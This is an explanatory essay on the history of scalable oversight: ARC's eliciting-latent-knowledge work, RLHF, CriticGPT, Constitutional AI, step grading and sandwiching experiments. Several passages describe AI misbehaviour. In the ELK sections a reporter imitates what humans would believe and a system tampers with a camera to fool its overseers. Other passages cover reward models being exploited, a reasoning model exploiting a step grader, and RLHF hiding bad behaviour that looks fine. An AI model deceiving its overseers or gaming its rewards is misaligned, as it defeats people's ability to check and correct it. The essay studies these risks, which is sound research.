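5. Later, the SmartVault system finds a way to tamper with the camera that depends on something outside even the improved understanding. The predictor takes the tampering into account, and the reporter says the diamond is safe.

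The argument depends on cost, because step 3 applies only if there is a limit to what developers can spend on assistants. Christiano and colleagues claim only that the gap between science and gradient descent is plausible. They allow that a builder might close it by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, but they did not see how to show this. Someone who cares less than Christiano about competitiveness could accept every step and still expect amplification to work on the systems people will build. Christiano and colleagues describe a similar hope that developers might use debate or recursive reward modeling only for weaker systems, which could then help find a better method for stronger ones.

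The argument did not lead Christiano to abandon amplification either. The report gives a rough plan for producing a reward that is safe to maximize. People with amplified assistants search for the knowledge that an unaligned system would have learned, and a solution to ELK translates that knowledge into familiar terms. The people then score possible futures, and a reward model learns their scores. ELK was meant to supply a step that amplification lacked, and Christiano and colleagues believed that much of the plan's difficulty lay in this step.

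Imitative generalization would avoid the resource problem, because gradient descent itself would improve the people's understanding. But the most accurate model of the world may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a thief. People who adopted it could predict the video without being able to say what was happening in it. Christiano and colleagues call the task of matching the model's concepts to human ones ontology identification. They compare it to locating ourselves in the source code of a simulation we live in. Civilization might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out that code, but given a running copy, we might locate ourselves in it within a few years.

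### Penalizing the human simulator

If no set of labels can separate the two reporters, training has to select one on some other basis. Christiano and colleagues tried penalizing reporters for how they reach their answers.

| What training penalizes | Why the direct translator should do better | The breaker's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It only has to match concepts, while the human simulator needs a complete model of how people reason. | If the predictor is large enough, matching the concepts is more complicated. |
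| Computing time | It can reuse the predictor's work. | The training questions may be easy for the simulated human. |
| Use of the predictor's later calculations | The predictor works out the theft before it works out the final video. | If the thief disables the camera first, what people will believe is settled before the theft. |
| Working equally well with many predictors | It fits only the predictor it translates. | The human simulator can check which predictor it has and give nonsense answers for the others. |
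| Suspicious patterns across many cases | The human simulator makes up each answer separately. | It may learn to keep its answers consistent. |

For each of these penalties, the breaker can describe a case where it fails. Christiano and colleagues were still encouraged, because several of the penalties defeated the simplest version of the human simulator, and it was no longer clear to them that the problem had any fundamental obstacle.

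Christiano also suggested to Filan that training could consider why a reporter's answers agree with each other. For example, barking is more likely if a dog is in the room, and the reporter's answers about dogs and barking should reflect that. The human simulator could pass a test for agreement alone by giving the answers people expect. As an extreme case, Christiano imagined agreement that comes from a single weight in the network, which is a much simpler explanation than some complicated correlation in the input. To reward the right kind of explanation, developers would first need a way to find and compare explanations of what a network does.

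### Objections to working on the worst case

Christiano was reasonably optimistic that the game would end with a training method for which nobody could describe a way to fail. He knew that few people agreed. Researchers at AI companies and at MIRI disagreed about nearly everything else, but many in both groups expected him to spend years making no real progress and then give up.

Many machine learning researchers told Christiano and colleagues that theoretical work on alignment gets too little feedback from reality and is too weakly connected to the actual risks. Christiano and colleagues shared many of these concerns, but argued that the game provides its own feedback, since each counterexample shows a definite way for a proposal to fail. They could also consider many training methods on paper in the time it would take to program one. And they could study failures that the models of 2021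 were too weak to exhibit, which might matter if little time passed between the first such failures and a catastrophe.

A harder objection is that the game may eliminate methods that would work. The Alignment Research Center accepts this on its website, saying that its approach may completely miss strategies that use the structure of realistic machine learning models. One example is simply training the reporter on easy questions. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible that a reporter trained this way would stay honest, since the predictor already has the information and translating it may be the most natural way to answer. They rejected the method because they could imagine it failing. Only experiments can show whether it fails on real networks, and if it doesn't, researchers who followed the game's rules have been looking for an alternative they don't need.

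How much this matters depends partly on how strange the reasoning of advanced AI systems will be. Christiano told Filan that the optimists at AI companies expected systems to think quickly but in ways people could mostly follow. He thought fast, understandable reasoning would achieve more than most people realized, but he worked on the cases where it wouldn't be enough. Some optimists also doubted that aligned systems had to be fully competitive. They expected companies to accept a slightly slower or less intelligent system if the alternative might destroy the world.

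By contrast, MIRI's researchers, especially Yudkowsky, doubted that anyone could separate a system's knowledge from its goals, because they thought intelligence develops in the service of a goal and makes little sense without one. They also expected that even if Christiano found a good algorithm, developers would build something simpler and more dangerous instead, or would get the algorithm wrong on their only try.

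### After the report

In December 2021, ARC hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 toward either a solution to ELK or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. Christiano gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year that would change the researchers' overall view. He told Filan that if the theory was not making progress, he would mostly know by the end of 2022 and could wind the work down.

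No solution appeared, but ARC continued its theoretical work. It turned to explaining what a network does, which it considered the most promising approach to the agenda in the ELK report. ARC hoped that developers who understood why a model normally does well could detect when it was doing well for an unusual reason. It calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. In the SmartVault, the camera normally shows a diamond because there is one. If a plan would make the camera show a diamond for some other reason, that would be a warning sign, even if nobody understood how the plan did it.

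According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later overview by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), most of the work now concerns a simpler task. The aim is to estimate a network's average behavior from its weights, rather than by running it on examples and assuming that it will behave similarly on other inputs. ARC calls such an estimate mechanistic, though it has no exact definition of the word.

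The overview illustrates the idea with a problem about whole numbers. Give a number the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. What is the average value for all the numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion? Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them at random and finds 520 with +1 and 480 with −1. The values add up to 40. The usual estimate assumes that the remaining numbers are like the sample:

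40 / 1,000 = 0.04

A mechanistic estimate starts from the expectation that the two values are equally common, and that one number's value tells us nothing about another's. The 1,000 checked numbers then change the total by 40 and leave the estimate for all the others at zero:

40 / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.00000004

This is much closer to the truth, because mathematicians have proved that the two values balance out in the long run. But the method can go badly wrong if its assumptions are false. ARC answers that whenever such an estimate fails, some structure explains the failure, and that a better estimate can take that structure into account.

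ARC's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, extends this idea to neural networks. It states that for any type of network and any level of precision, some mechanistic method will do at least as well as sampling, on average over networks of that type with random weights. ARC has found a method that does better than sampling for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network, when the inputs follow a bell curve. The method starts with statistics of the inputs, uses them to calculate the same statistics for the first layer's outputs, and continues one layer at a time.

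This matters for safety because sampling is almost useless for detecting very rare failures. If a system does something catastrophic in one decision out of a quadrillion, a test of a million decisions has about a one in a billion chance of catching it. ARC hopes to estimate the probability of catastrophe from what the network has learned and train the network to lower that estimate. A finished network might be impossible to decipher, so ARC plans to record each new piece of structure as it forms during training.

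ARC has not yet worked out most of this plan. The networks that matter have trained weights rather than random ones, and according to the overview, ARC doesn't fully understand a single interesting example of how to find structure in trained weights and use it in an estimate. ARC has also spent very little time on inputs like those that real chatbots receive, or on what the finished system should be aligned to. Mechanistic anomaly detection, the part closest to the original question about the diamond, is "mostly on the back burner", and nobody has stated it as a precise conjecture. By that account, ARC has not met either half of its hope for 2022, and its clearest results are on a more basic problem than ELK.

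### Christiano's odds in 2026

When Christiano returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director, he described its agenda as resting on two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. If simulated billiard balls keep ending up on one side of the table, somebody can eventually work out why. Nobody can do this for a large language model. Researchers can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a type of math problem, but they can't predict the rate by analyzing the network. Christiano thinks this is only because the network is so much larger than anything mathematicians have explained, and he considers the first bet very likely to succeed.

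The other bet is that explaining what a network has learned is not much harder than training it. He gives this less than an even chance. In 2021 the breaker raised the same kind of problem against AI-assisted labeling, supposing that teaching people what the predictor knows might take much more effort than training the predictor. ARC now hopes that gradient descent can find the explanations as well as the behavior, so that people don't have to discover them through science.

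Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. This isn't directly comparable to his 50 percent estimate in 2021, which was the chance that a solution to ELK is possible at all, with no deadline. The new estimate requires ARC to find methods that work on real models in time. He estimates that a few years of ARC's work will lower the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for instance from 20 percent to 19.6 percent. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

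Christiano calls ARC's work the most promising single backup plan if current methods stop working. He thinks there is a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Even if they don't, developers could still fail by applying them badly. Looking back at his 2016 argument for work on prosaic AI, he wrote that he had focused too much on inventing new methods. He now believes the large majority of alignment research should aim at a scientific understanding of the systems people are already building.

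## Why did the laboratories put plain human feedback first?

The laboratories developed plain RLHF before they tried the recursive methods, rather than falling back on it when those proved too hard. Christiano, Leike and colleagues published their version of RLHF in June 2017, more than a year before the amplification experiments and the agenda in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. Christiano had sketched amplification in 2016, but he couldn't build it without a way to train a network on a small number of expensive human judgments. RLHF was supposed to be the first component, but the laboratories kept it and postponed the rest.

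In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, his 2023 defense of the work, Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical, so they had little interest in the deeper problems that might appear once it worked. He wanted to show that it was practical so that people would start on those problems.

### Backflips

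His first idea was a demonstration with simulated feedback. Dario Amodei, then his manager at OpenAI, persuaded him that real people would be more convincing. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. A person watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, which took her three to five seconds. If the reward model assigns the two clips total rewards of *r*₁ and *r*₂, it puts the chance that she prefers the first at

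1 / (1 + e^(*r*₂ − *r*₁))

The predicted chance that the person chooses the first clip is 50 percent when the two clips have equal rewards and 88 percent when the first clip's reward is higher by 2. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly gives the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the rewards until the predicted chances fit the person's choices.

With 700 comparisons, the agents did nearly as well on eight robot tasks as agents trained on the true reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips without a hand-written reward function, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour to collect. Even with 5,500 comparisons, the agents fell short of ordinary reinforcement learning in several Atari games, but they beat it in the driving game Enduro. The game gives points only for passing other cars, while people also rewarded the agent for getting closer to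 them.

These results dealt with the objection about cost. People had judged less than 1 percent of what the agents did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labor at the American minimum wage, so cheaper feedback would no longer have saved much.

### From style to summaries

Christiano next wanted to apply RLHF to language models by the middle of 2018 and have a first version of amplification running on top of it by the end of the year. He says both schedules were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. A 2017 trial with an older kind of language model didn't look good enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, also planned to start with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate. In 2018 he started a larger team to work on language models.

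The team's first results came from GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had it continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. After 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred the tuned model's text to the original model's 86 percent of the time. To keep the model from chasing reward into gibberish, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward *r*:

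*r* − β × log(*π*/*ρ*)

Here *π* is the probability that the tuned model gives a piece of text, *ρ* is the probability that the original model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the tuned model is 100 times as likely as the original to write something, the penalty is about 4.6β. The tuned model can therefore move toward what people like, but the penalty grows as it moves away from ordinary writing.

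Summarization went less well, even with 60,000 comparisons. The models became "smart copiers", as Ziegler and colleagues called them, copying whole sentences from the text and skipping irrelevant openings. Labelers preferred these summaries to ones that people had written. The researchers suspected that some labelers were using a shortcut, since copied sentences are easy to verify and nobody had told the labelers to penalize copying. Human oversight was already a weak point, even though the task required only the ability to read. When choosing the best of four summaries, labelers agreed with the researchers 46 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent agreement among the researchers and 25 percent expected from guessing.

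Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues addressed that problem in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) by training the labelers, answering their questions in a shared chat room and monitoring their work. Labelers now agreed with researchers on 77 percent of choices between two summaries, about as often as researchers agreed with each other.

The models summarized Reddit posts, and people compared the results with summaries written by the posters themselves. People preferred the summaries from an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, 61 percent of the time. They preferred those from a model ten times as large, which had only learned to imitate human summaries, 43 percent of the time. Part of the difference arose because the RLHF models wrote longer summaries, but correcting for length lowered their score by only about 5 percentage points.

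The same project ran into the failure seen with frozen reward models in Atari games. Weakening the penalty on an earlier reward model at first produced summaries that people liked more, then ones they liked less. Eventually the reward model gave the highest scores to the summaries people liked least.

### InstructGPT

After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team. Some of its members, led by Ryan Lowe, began to apply RLHF to OpenAI's commercial models. Others began training models on tasks where people needed AI help, which led to the book summaries. When Christiano left at the start of 2021, Leike, who had co-written the recursive reward modeling proposal, took over the team, and both lines of work continued.

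The commercial work produced InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers for GPT-3 to imitate and then ranked the resulting models' answers for RLHF. Most of the requests came from customers, who wanted stories, ideas, rewritten text and answers to questions.

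People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the request, its answers included made-up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used less than 2 percent of the computation used to train GPT-3. Using human feedback to improve a model for these customers took much less computation than making the model larger.

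### Why it was enough for a time

Ouyang and colleagues defended RLHF as competitive because it was cheap and, after an adjustment to the training, the model kept most of its other abilities. They also said that working on a real product let them learn quickly what did and didn't help. They acknowledged that they were not directly addressing the problems that arise only with superhuman systems, but described RLHF as a building block for debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling.

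Christiano gave a technical reason for the delay in the recursive work. In a reply to critics of his 2023 defense, he wrote that he had expected debate and methods for dividing up tasks to start giving interesting results with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. He had been wrong by about two orders of magnitude. As assistants, the models available before 2021 often misread the text and invented errors, which wasted the overseer's time.

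Another reason can be inferred, though none of these papers gives it: people could still judge most of what the models wrote. A contractor can tell whether a story about a bear at the beach follows the instructions, and InstructGPT's mistakes were often obvious. When a user asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers suspected they had caused this by telling labelers to reward humility.

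OpenAI also generally told labelers to skip requests that required expertise they didn't have. This makes sense for collecting clean data, but it leaves out the cases that recursive methods are for. The model still learned to answer questions about code and to follow instructions in other languages, though these made up a tiny part of its training. As long as good behavior carried over from easy requests to harder ones, OpenAI had less need for an overseer who could judge the harder ones.

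Commercial incentives probably mattered too. RLHF improved a product that customers were already using, while a chain of assistants would have needed several rounds of training before customers noticed any benefit. That would favor RLHF even at a company whose researchers considered it only a first step. The papers don't say how OpenAI weighed the two approaches.

### Critics for summaries

Leike's team took a step toward the recursion in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). They trained a model to point out flaws in summaries, including its own. In one example, the quiet king in a story turns out to be Steve, the hero of the video game Minecraft. The model's summary places the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention the video game.

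The researchers asked labelers to find as many flaws as they could in a summary. Half the time, the labelers also saw eight critiques by the model and could adopt or edit any of them. With this help, they found about 50 percent more flaws. The share of the model's summaries in which they found something wrong rose from 54 to 78 percent, and the average rating they gave those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

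Those figures may only show that labelers believed whatever the model told them. To check, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Labelers found the flaw 27 percent of the time without assistance and 45 percent of the time with it, so even with help they missed more than half. The writers of the summaries judged 71 percent of the assisted critiques valid, and 73 percent of the unassisted ones, so the additional critiques were about as sound as the rest.

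Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the model could put into words everything it had noticed. They had it write two summaries and chose between them in two ways. In one, the model estimated which summary was more likely to contain a flaw. In the other, it wrote a critique of each, and a person decided which critique described the more serious problem. Choosing by the model's estimates yielded better summaries than choosing by its critiques, and the gap was about as wide for large models as for small ones.

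One explanation is that the model detects flaws that it doesn't describe. Another is that it picked up on something superficial, such as a careless labeler's writing style. On two of the study's four artificial tasks, addition and reading comprehension, the critiques did better than the estimates. The summary result still resembles ARC's problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that critiques can't help if the model can't describe what is wrong.

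The experiment stopped short of recursive reward modeling. The researchers showed that critiques changed people's judgments, but they didn't use those judgments to train a better summarizer. They suggested this as a possible next step, followed by critics of the critics. Summaries were also an easy test, since a labeler needed at most about ten minutes to judge one, and the critiques didn't save any time.

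### A plan to automate the research

In August 2022 OpenAI published a plan for alignment research by Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. OpenAI would train AI systems with human feedback, train them to help people evaluate other systems, and eventually train them to do alignment research. The three did not expect RLHF alone to be enough for systems with general human-level abilities. They described the recursive methods as the next stage and gave critiques and book summaries as early examples.

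Once the aim was to automate alignment research, those methods no longer had to keep working however capable AI became. The new plan required people to supervise AI systems only until the systems could do alignment research faster and better than people, and so help find a method for aligning their successors. A few levels of assistance might be enough to get that far, even if errors would ruin a longer chain.

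The plan to automate alignment research again relied on the idea that judging is easier than doing. Leike doubted that people could judge alignment proposals without AI help, so the plan still needed some form of scalable oversight.

In July 2023 OpenAI formed the Superalignment team around this aim, with Leike and Sutskever in charge. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far and set a goal of solving the main technical problems within four years. The team first planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability.

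### CriticGPT

The team's main test of assisted evaluation used computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reviews ChatGPT's answers. In one case, a user wants a function that opens only files in a folder called "safedir". ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's location begins with that name. CriticGPT points out that an attacker could get around the check by giving another folder a name that starts the same way, such as "safedir2".

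To train a critic, people have to know which critiques are right, and they often can't tell. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them. They asked the contractors to make sure that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, knowing where at least one real bug was. The rest of the training followed the usual steps of RLHF.

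For comparison, other contractors reviewed Python code without help. They had a median of five years' experience with the language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did, and raters preferred its critiques more than 80 percent of the time. On ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63 percent of the time. The 63 percent figure is a better guide to practical use, because inserted bugs are not typical of the errors language models make.

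CriticGPT also invented bugs that weren't there, and did so much more often than people. A critic that lists more problems catches more real ones and makes more false claims. To control this, the researchers had the system generate 28 candidate critiques and choose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + *k* × number of passages criticized

A higher *k* gives longer lists. McAleese and colleagues did not know which value would produce the best training data. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false claims. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own.

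The researchers then tried the critic on ChatGPT training data that a labeler had rated flawless, most of which was not code. When the critic claimed to find a problem, a second person reviewed the answer and the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the second person agreed there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without a critique, second reviewers found such a problem in only 6 percent of flawless-rated answers. The comparison may overstate how much the critic helped, since people saw critiques only for answers it had already flagged. But the results do show that OpenAI's ordinary feedback contained errors that a model could help people find.

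Nobody tested whether the critiques lead to a better coding model. That would have required two complete rounds of RLHF, one with critiques and one without, which McAleese and colleagues considered too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would improve the training, but warned that critics might introduce biases. If the critic always overlooks one kind of bug and the contractors come to rely on the critic, the trained model could learn to produce bugs of that kind. McAleese and colleagues called critique only the first step of recursive reward modeling and did not know whether it would support a second.

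By the time the paper appeared, the Superalignment team no longer existed. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. He did not suggest that assisted evaluation had failed as a research idea. He joined Anthropic to lead a team working on scalable oversight and automated alignment research, so the 2022 plan continued there.

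### Did RLHF mainly speed up AI?

Some people in AI safety think the work on RLHF did more harm than good because it made AI systems useful enough to sell. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made this argument to Christiano in early 2023. He argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the GPT-3 of 2020, and that it accounted for most of ChatGPT's success. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of additional investment.

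Christiano replied that other changes mattered more. ChatGPT was easy for anyone to try, and it talked directly to users, whereas earlier models had been tools for programmers. The underlying model had also improved since GPT-3, and few people outside the field had noticed. He thought training on examples of good conversations, without reinforcement learning, would have had a very similar effect.

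Christiano and Habryka disagreed partly about what counted as investment. Habryka meant a total of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, including what Google and Microsoft spend internally. Ten billion dollars is 2 to 5 percent of that, and Christiano was willing to accept an effect of that size. He guessed that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly into general AI and worried about a race between Google and Microsoft.

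They remained further apart on how much of this to blame on RLHF. Microsoft's Bing chatbot became notorious for hostile replies in February 2023. Habryka cited an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that the alternatives to RLHF could not produce a sellable product. Another participant answered that Microsoft had just trained it badly, since the chatbot repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Both were guessing about how Microsoft had trained it, so the case is weak evidence either way. One commenter suggested that RLHF may do more to prevent terrible answers than to improve good ones, which could matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to release a model.

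Critics also say that RLHF hides problems, because it trains models out of behavior that looks bad but not out of bad behavior that looks fine. Christiano agreed that this can happen, but answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or with a deliberately weak overseer whose mistakes a stronger one can detect. He added that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of a model misleading its overseer, and that without it developers would have hidden the same problems by cruder means.

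He thought the work was worth doing because researchers learn more from a system they have built than from arguments about a hypothetical one. He still considered debate and recursive reward modeling plausible ways to align mildly superhuman systems, and both build directly on RLHF. He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

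Habryka noticed a tension in this defense, because people who worked on RLHF had told him both that their work made a difference and that somebody else would have done it anyway. Christiano answered that others would have done it later, once it was worth money, and that doing it early left more time for the next step. But he conceded that most of the follow-up work had not gone well with models as small as GPT-3, so safety researchers could have left RLHF to others and spent those years on something that worked at a smaller scale. He called this the most compelling argument against the impact of the RLHF work.

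The early start was therefore valuable mainly if researchers used the extra time. Between 2021 and 2024, OpenAI published the book-summary project and the two studies of critics. The book-summary project trained a model with a form of recursive feedback, but neither study of critics used the improved judgments to train a better model. Meanwhile, RLHF had become a standard part of building commercial language models.

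## Which parts are in use in scalable oversight today?

AI models now routinely grade other AI models during training, often with no person making the individual judgments. Only parts of the proposals made between 2014 and 2018 are still in use. Some current methods have documented links to those proposals, through citations or through researchers who worked on them, while others only resemble them.

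| Piece of the old proposals | Where it is now | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| A fast model learns to predict slow human judgments | Reward models in commercial training | Direct, through RLHF |
| AI helps to judge AI | Models grade answers against written principles during training | Partly direct, but no person makes each judgment |
| The overseer judges single steps | Graded steps in mathematical reasoning, and MONA | Direct for MONA, shared researchers for the rest |
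| Assistants help a person judge | Critics and fact-checking assistants, mostly in experiments | Direct |
| A tree of small tasks | Book summaries and a trial tool for specifying software | Direct |
| A chain of overseers, each helping to train the next | Experiments with games and small models | Direct |

### Feedback from written principles

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced one kind of human feedback with feedback from a model. One of them, Dario Amodei, had worked on the 2018 amplification experiments. Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbor's wifi, and the model explains how. A program asks the model to criticize its answer using one of 16 written principles, and then to write a better answer. Developers train the model on the improved answers.

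In the next stage, the model compares two answers to the same request and picks the one that better fits a principle. A reward model learns from these choices, and the rest of the training follows RLHF. Bai and colleagues used about 183,000 such comparisons to make the model less harmful. They still relied on people for about 135,000 comparisons of helpfulness.

The critiques in Constitutional AI resemble the ones OpenAI's models had written about summaries, but in OpenAI's work a person read the critiques and made the decision. Amplification uses a team of copies, while Constitutional AI uses a single model as the grader, which need not be more capable than the model in training. This works when a model can already recognize a harmful answer and only has to learn not to give one. If the model can't tell that a proof is wrong, a principle in favor of correct proofs won't help.

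Human judgment goes mostly into the principles. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) points out that people still have to write the rules, and that developers use human input to train AI graders and human judgments to evaluate them. When a case comes up that the writers didn't foresee, the model has to interpret the principles, whereas Hugh could think further about the case himself.

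Other laboratories have used similar methods. *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a judge model that reads the company's safety policies and scores answers during reinforcement learning. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models. The company says Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. This is AI-assisted grading in a commercial system, but Anthropic does not describe a hierarchy of assistants in which each level helps people judge the next.

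### Grading the steps

Hugh was supposed to rate each of Arthur's actions, and Ought wanted to supervise reasoning rather than results. Process supervision applies the same idea to the written reasoning of language models by having people or a reward model score every step instead of only the final answer.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, including Geoffrey Irving, compared feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers, using grade-school math problems. Both produced about the same share of correct final answers, but they differed in the quality of the reasoning. A model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning if its mistakes cancel out. With feedback on the steps, only 3.4 percent of the solutions with correct answers contained faulty reasoning, compared with 14 percent for the best earlier method.

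OpenAI researchers, including Leike, then tried harder problems from mathematics competitions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected about 800,000 human labels for single steps and trained a reward model on them. It scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is right. If nine steps are each 99 percent likely to be right and a tenth is 30 percent likely, the solution scores

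0.99⁹ × 0.3 ≈ 0.27

For each problem, the reward model selected the attempt it scored highest out of 1,860. That attempt was correct 78 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a reward model trained only on final answers. The researchers used the reward model to select among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

Step grading has not become the standard way to train reasoning models. DeepSeek tried it for its R1 model and reported in January 2025 that steps were hard to define and hard to check, and that the model could easily exploit the step grader. It rewarded correct final answers instead. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) lists such automatically checkable rewards, alongside RLHF, as a current way to train models. These rewards work for a math problem with a known answer but not for an infrastructure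 bill, and step grading doesn't help with the bill either unless somebody can judge the steps.

### Letting experts check afterwards

To check whether an overseer judged correctly, researchers need to know the right answer. In 2019 Leike had trouble finding tasks suitable for such tests. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a test called sandwiching, in which researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts check the results only at the end.

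In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get a language model to give sound medical advice. They aren't allowed to consult a doctor or medical literature. The model was trained on much medical research, but also on outdated studies and bad advice from the internet, so they can't simply trust its answers. If they repeatedly succeed on the first attempt, that gives some reason to trust their method on tasks where no expert exists.

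Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version at Anthropic. Participants could talk to a chatbot but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced experts. One task used exam questions from many subjects. In the other, participants had five minutes to answer a question about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Five people answered 100 questions in each task. The researchers excluded one person from each group who had outperformed the chatbot without help.

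The remaining participants scored about 10 percentage points higher with the chatbot than the chatbot did alone, and up to 36 points higher than they had without it. Bowman and colleagues group amplification, recursive reward modeling and self-critique as a family of methods that such tests could evaluate. They did not test any of these methods, since their participants just talked with the chatbot.

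This experiment is weak evidence that the inductive step in iterated amplification works, although some people cite it in support. Nobody trained a new model on the participants' answers, and the chatbot made mistakes without trying to mislead anyone. A later reanalysis also gives a less encouraging explanation for part of the gain.

### Overseeing a model or agreeing with it

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found that in Bowman's exam task, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. They suggest that some participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise copied the chatbot. Suppose a person knows 20 percent of the answers, and the chatbot is right 65 percent of the time on every kind of question. Together they score

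0.20 + 0.80 × 0.65 = 0.72

This is 7 points better than the chatbot, although she never noticed one of its mistakes. The advantage disappears once the chatbot has all the information she has.

Recchia and colleagues designed their experiment so that this strategy would not help. They gave 192 people two-choice questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Few participants knew anything about these subjects. Each person answered four questions, three of which GPT-3.5 got right when asked directly. People were right 55 percent of the time on their own and 71 percent after questioning GPT-3.5, which was still worse than the model's 75 percent.

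Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made no significant difference overall, but those participants did better on the questions the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

They also read the 72 conversations in which the model was wrong at first but the person reached the right answer. In 20 of them, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people caught the model contradicting itself or combined its statements into a better answer. These techniques depend on the model being inconsistent, so people would find fewer contradictions in a model that deceived them competently or made the same mistake consistently.

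The conversations were short, so the next study gave people more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, a participant read GPT-4's answer and reasoning and then spent about 20 minutes looking for evidence online. Half the participants also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. One point was to look up two Lojban verbs to find out which means "cry" and which means "scream".

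The group with the list was right 73 percent of the time, and the other group 74 percent. GPT-4 was again right 75 percent of the time, so accepting all its answers would have worked at least as well as doing research. Research made both groups more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

Recursive reward modeling depends on assistants that help people evaluate answers, but here an assistant that pointed to the right questions did not help people find the mistakes. GPT-4 was not trained to give such help, and current models might suggest better checks, though they would also make more convincing mistakes.

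### Amplified oversight

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), restates the aim of the early proposals under the name amplified oversight. Jain and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, explain that "scalable oversight" can be misunderstood as checking very many outputs. "Amplified oversight" refers to using AI to help people judge systems that may surpass them.

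DeepMind's plan begins with informed oversight, a term Christiano had used for examining how a system reached its answer. Overseers could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the system knew when it produced an output, and were always right when they endorsed it. That is too much to hope for, so DeepMind aims to come as close as possible to the judgment of a person who understands the system's reasons and has unlimited time to think. That judgment is very close to the rating Hugh would give after long reflection. Finding out what the system knows is the problem ARC called eliciting latent knowledge.

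DeepMind expects less of amplified oversight than Christiano did. It uses the method against specification gaming, in which developers reward the wrong thing. It relies on other methods for the risk that a system learns a goal that matches the reward in training but leads to harm in new situations. Christiano's induction needed both problems solved in every round.

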